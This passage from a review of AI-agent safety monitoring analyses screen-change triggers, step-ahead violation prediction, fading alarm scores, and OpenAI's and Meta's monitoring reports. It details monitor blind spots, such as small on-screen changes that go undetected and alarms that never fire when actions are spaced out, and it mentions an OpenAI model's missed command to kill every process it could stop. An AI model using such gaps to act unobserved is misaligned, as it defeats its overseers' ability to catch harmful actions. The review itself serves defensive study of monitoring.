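- If nothing changes, a periodic probe still runs the small model every second, because a page that is loading can look completely still.

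Depending on the answers, the software interrupts the large model's reasoning, cancels an action that no longer matches what is on the screen, or has the agent look again.

With one large model on 100 desktop tasks, the time spent outside the model's reasoning fell by 33 percent. The share of actions taken after the screen had changed fell from 17.4 to 8.3 percent. The agent completed 68.0 percent of tasks, compared with 66.3 percent on the fixed schedule, a difference within the variation between runs. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, the success rate rose from 39.5 to 44.2 percent with the large model and stayed at 34.7 percent with a smaller one.

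Most of the saving comes from the variation in waiting times. After an action, the screen took a median of 1.2 seconds to settle, with a mean of 2.1 seconds and a 99th percentile of 15.8 seconds. A fixed wait of 15.8 seconds would be long enough for 99 percent of steps, but the agent would wait over 13 seconds longer than necessary in an average step. NightWatch needs at least 0.65 seconds to recognise that the screen has settled: on average 0.05 seconds until the next frame, 0.3 seconds without a change and about 0.3 seconds for the small model's answer. Su and colleagues point out that if every screen took equally long to settle, a fixed wait would be best and NightWatch would only add delay.

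On the ten web tasks with short-lived notifications, NightWatch did no better than the fixed schedule (33.3 against 36.7 percent). The agent often needs several seconds to choose an action, and by then the notification may be gone. A quick trigger doesn't help if the response takes longer than the event lasts. The same would apply to a safety reviewer that starts immediately but needs a minute to reach a verdict.

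The change detector can miss things too, because it ignores changes to less than 0.04 percent of the screen, or about 29 by 29 pixels on an ordinary display. A small icon showing that a file is public could be that small. The periodic probe might still detect the icon if it stays on the screen.

### Predicting a violation several steps ahead

A reviewer could intervene before a violation if it knew which runs were heading towards one. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) estimates this from earlier runs. Its monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Making an irreversible network call, such as sending an email, after reading sensitive data counts as a violation.

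The monitor then needs the probability of moving from each level to each other level in one step. From "mild", the recorded runs stayed at "mild" with probability 0.74, rose to "elevated" with probability 0.13, and went straight to "violated" with probability 0.13. From "elevated", the probability of a violation in the next step was 0.07. The probability that an agent at "mild" violates the rules within two steps is therefore

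0.13 + 0.74 · 0.13 + 0.13 · 0.07 = 0.235

Repeating the calculation for five steps gives about 46 percent on average. The probability varies widely between kinds of task, so Dhodapkar and Pishori estimate a separate table for each. An agent at "mild" has an 85 percent chance of a violation within five steps if it is doing research and communication, but less than 5 percent if it is fixing code. The monitor intervenes when the probability of a violation exceeds a threshold.

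The monitor was tested on 72 simulated runs, 38 of which contained a violation. It was compared with a keyword rule and a small language model that judged each step either alone or with the three most recent actions as context.

| Monitor | Violating runs detected | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model, one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model, with recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
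| Step-ahead prediction | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The prediction came 3.7 steps before the violation on average. With so few runs, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 27 percent.

The comparison favours the prediction in at least one way, because the monitor sets its risk level with the same kind of rules that decided which runs contained a violation. These rules mostly consider which tools the agent uses, not the content of the email it sends. If the agent removed all personal details first, the run may still count as a violation, and a language model that correctly judged the email harmless would be marked wrong.

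A more serious doubt is that the monitor may have learned only to recognize the type of task. In the full set of 357 runs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs contained a violation, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling run at the first step, regardless of what the agent did, would detect 180 of the 186 violating runs (96.8 percent), with false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7 percent). That is almost exactly the result of the step-ahead prediction, so the test doesn't show that following the run adds anything to knowing the type of task.

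*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded runs to build an automaton whose current state is the agent's last activity, such as a search or an edit, and counts what usually comes next. Surprise is normally measured as −log₂ of the probability, so if agents run the tests after an edit 80 percent of the time and edit again 5 percent of the time, the tests score 0.3 and a second edit scores 4.3. A monitor built on such values ranked failing runs of a coding agent above successful ones before the runs had ended. It predicts failed tasks rather than broken rules, but surprise takes little compute to measure, and a surprising sequence could be a reason to start a review early.

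### Why a fading score stays on or off

Another low-overhead way to decide when to intervene is to keep a score that rises with every sign of trouble and falls over time. The alarm is on whenever the score is above a threshold. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, found that such an alarm can stay on for most of a run or never come on, depending mainly on how quickly the agent acts.

The simplest score in the study works like this. Each failed action adds 0.15, the score halves every 150 seconds, and it cannot exceed 1. The alarm threshold is 0.7. With Δt seconds since the last action, and e = 1 for a failed action and 0 for any other, the new score is

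s_new = min(1, s_old · 2^(−Δt/150) + 0.15 · e)

Suppose half of an agent's actions fail, so an action adds 0.075 on average. What happens next depends on Δt:

1. If actions are 1.5 seconds apart, the score loses only 0.7 percent of its value between them. At a score of 0.7 this is 0.005, far less than the average gain of 0.075. The score passes the threshold after about ten actions and keeps rising to 1.
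2. To fall from 1 to 0.7, the score needs 77 seconds without a failure. An agent that acts every 1.5 seconds and fails half the time never gives it that long, so the alarm stays on.
3. If actions are 60 seconds apart, the score loses 24 percent between them. Even if every action failed, it would level off at 0.62, so the alarm never comes on.
4. The switch happens where the average gain equals the loss at the threshold: 0.075 = 0.7 · (1 − 2^(−Δt/150)). This gives a Δt of about 25 seconds.

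The alarm comes on occasionally only near this point, where a change in the agent's speed can affect it as much as a change in its behaviour.

Modgil tested a more complicated score on 20 recorded runs of a coding agent. It came from a model with 18 emotion-like values, one of them labelled "frustration", with the same half-life and threshold. An earlier study had used this model without noticing that the software always gave it an elapsed time of zero, so the values never faded. Modgil replayed the runs with different times between actions:

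| Seconds between actions | Runs that reached the threshold | Alarm while above the threshold, median per run | Alarm on rising past the threshold, median per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 16 | 1 |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

To see where real agents fall in this table, Modgil timed five live debugging runs with a small, fast model. The median time between actions was 1.5 seconds and the longest was 15.9 seconds, so the alarm would nearly always stay on. A correction in the paper's second version limits this finding to the model and software Modgil measured. A companion study found that a commercial agent with larger models acted more slowly, and that the score never reached its maximum in the agent's shorter sessions.

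The last column of the table shows a rising-edge trigger, which raises an alarm only when the score rises past 0.7 and cannot raise another until the score has fallen below 0.5. In a live run of 32 actions, it fired once, when the score went from 0.603 to 0.750, while the ordinary alarm was on for 25 actions. In all of Modgil's tests, the rising-edge trigger fired at most three times per run.

This stops the alarm from firing constantly, but the alarm still never fires if actions are 150 seconds apart, because the score never reaches the threshold. It also doesn't fire again while the score stays high, so if the agent starts deleting files ten steps after the first alarm, no second alarm follows.

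The rising-edge trigger also failed to find the moments when people would have stepped in. It matched none of the nine moments that at least two human annotators had marked in one run. This is weak evidence against the trigger, though, because the annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict.

Another remedy is to reduce the score by a fixed amount per action instead of per second. Modgil tested a score that adds 1 for each failed action, subtracts 0.1 for every action, never falls below zero and raises an alarm at 1. The time between actions did not affect which actions raised alarms. But the alarm fired 26 times per run, in runs of 25 to 59 actions, because the score keeps rising whenever more than a tenth of actions fail. Someone still has to choose a rate of reduction that suits the agent's normal error rate.

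A fading score is also a poor substitute for a verdict on a temporal safety property, because once the property is violated, it stays violated however long the agent waits. If an agent pauses for ten minutes while a person approves its next action, a score with a half-life of 150 seconds falls to a sixteenth of its value, so little evidence of an earlier violation remains while that person is looking at the run.

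### What OpenAI and Meta report about their own monitoring

OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI does not report what share of the unwanted actions the safeguards caught or how many steps passed between an unwanted action and the alarm.

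The replay is a limited test even apart from the missing numbers. OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same action when a case runs again. The cases also came from incidents OpenAI already knew about, so the replay cannot test how the monitor handles violations nobody has noticed. "Low severity" may also partly reflect luck. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, and it did no damage because it timed out.

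OpenAI restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks, though the monitor could have missed one. OpenAI also says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt users less often, without weakening the safeguards. Outsiders cannot check whether the tuning weakened them, because detection rates from before and after it have not been published.

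Meta has published more figures, but they cover unreliable behaviour in general rather than safety violations. Nanda and colleagues ran language-model classifiers on 10 percent of daily traffic, about 8,000 runs, to measure how common each problem was. In a separate sample of nearly 43,000 runs, the classifiers found at least one problem in 29 percent.

A sample of 8,000 is large enough to estimate such a share to within about one percentage point. The classifiers' mistakes matter more than this sampling error. Nanda and colleagues required a precision of at least 80 percent, so up to a fifth of the flagged runs may not have had the problem, and precision does not account for problems that the classifiers missed. Classifying a sample can show that loops have become more common since last month, but it can't catch most individual cases, because nine out of ten runs with a loop are outside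 the sample.
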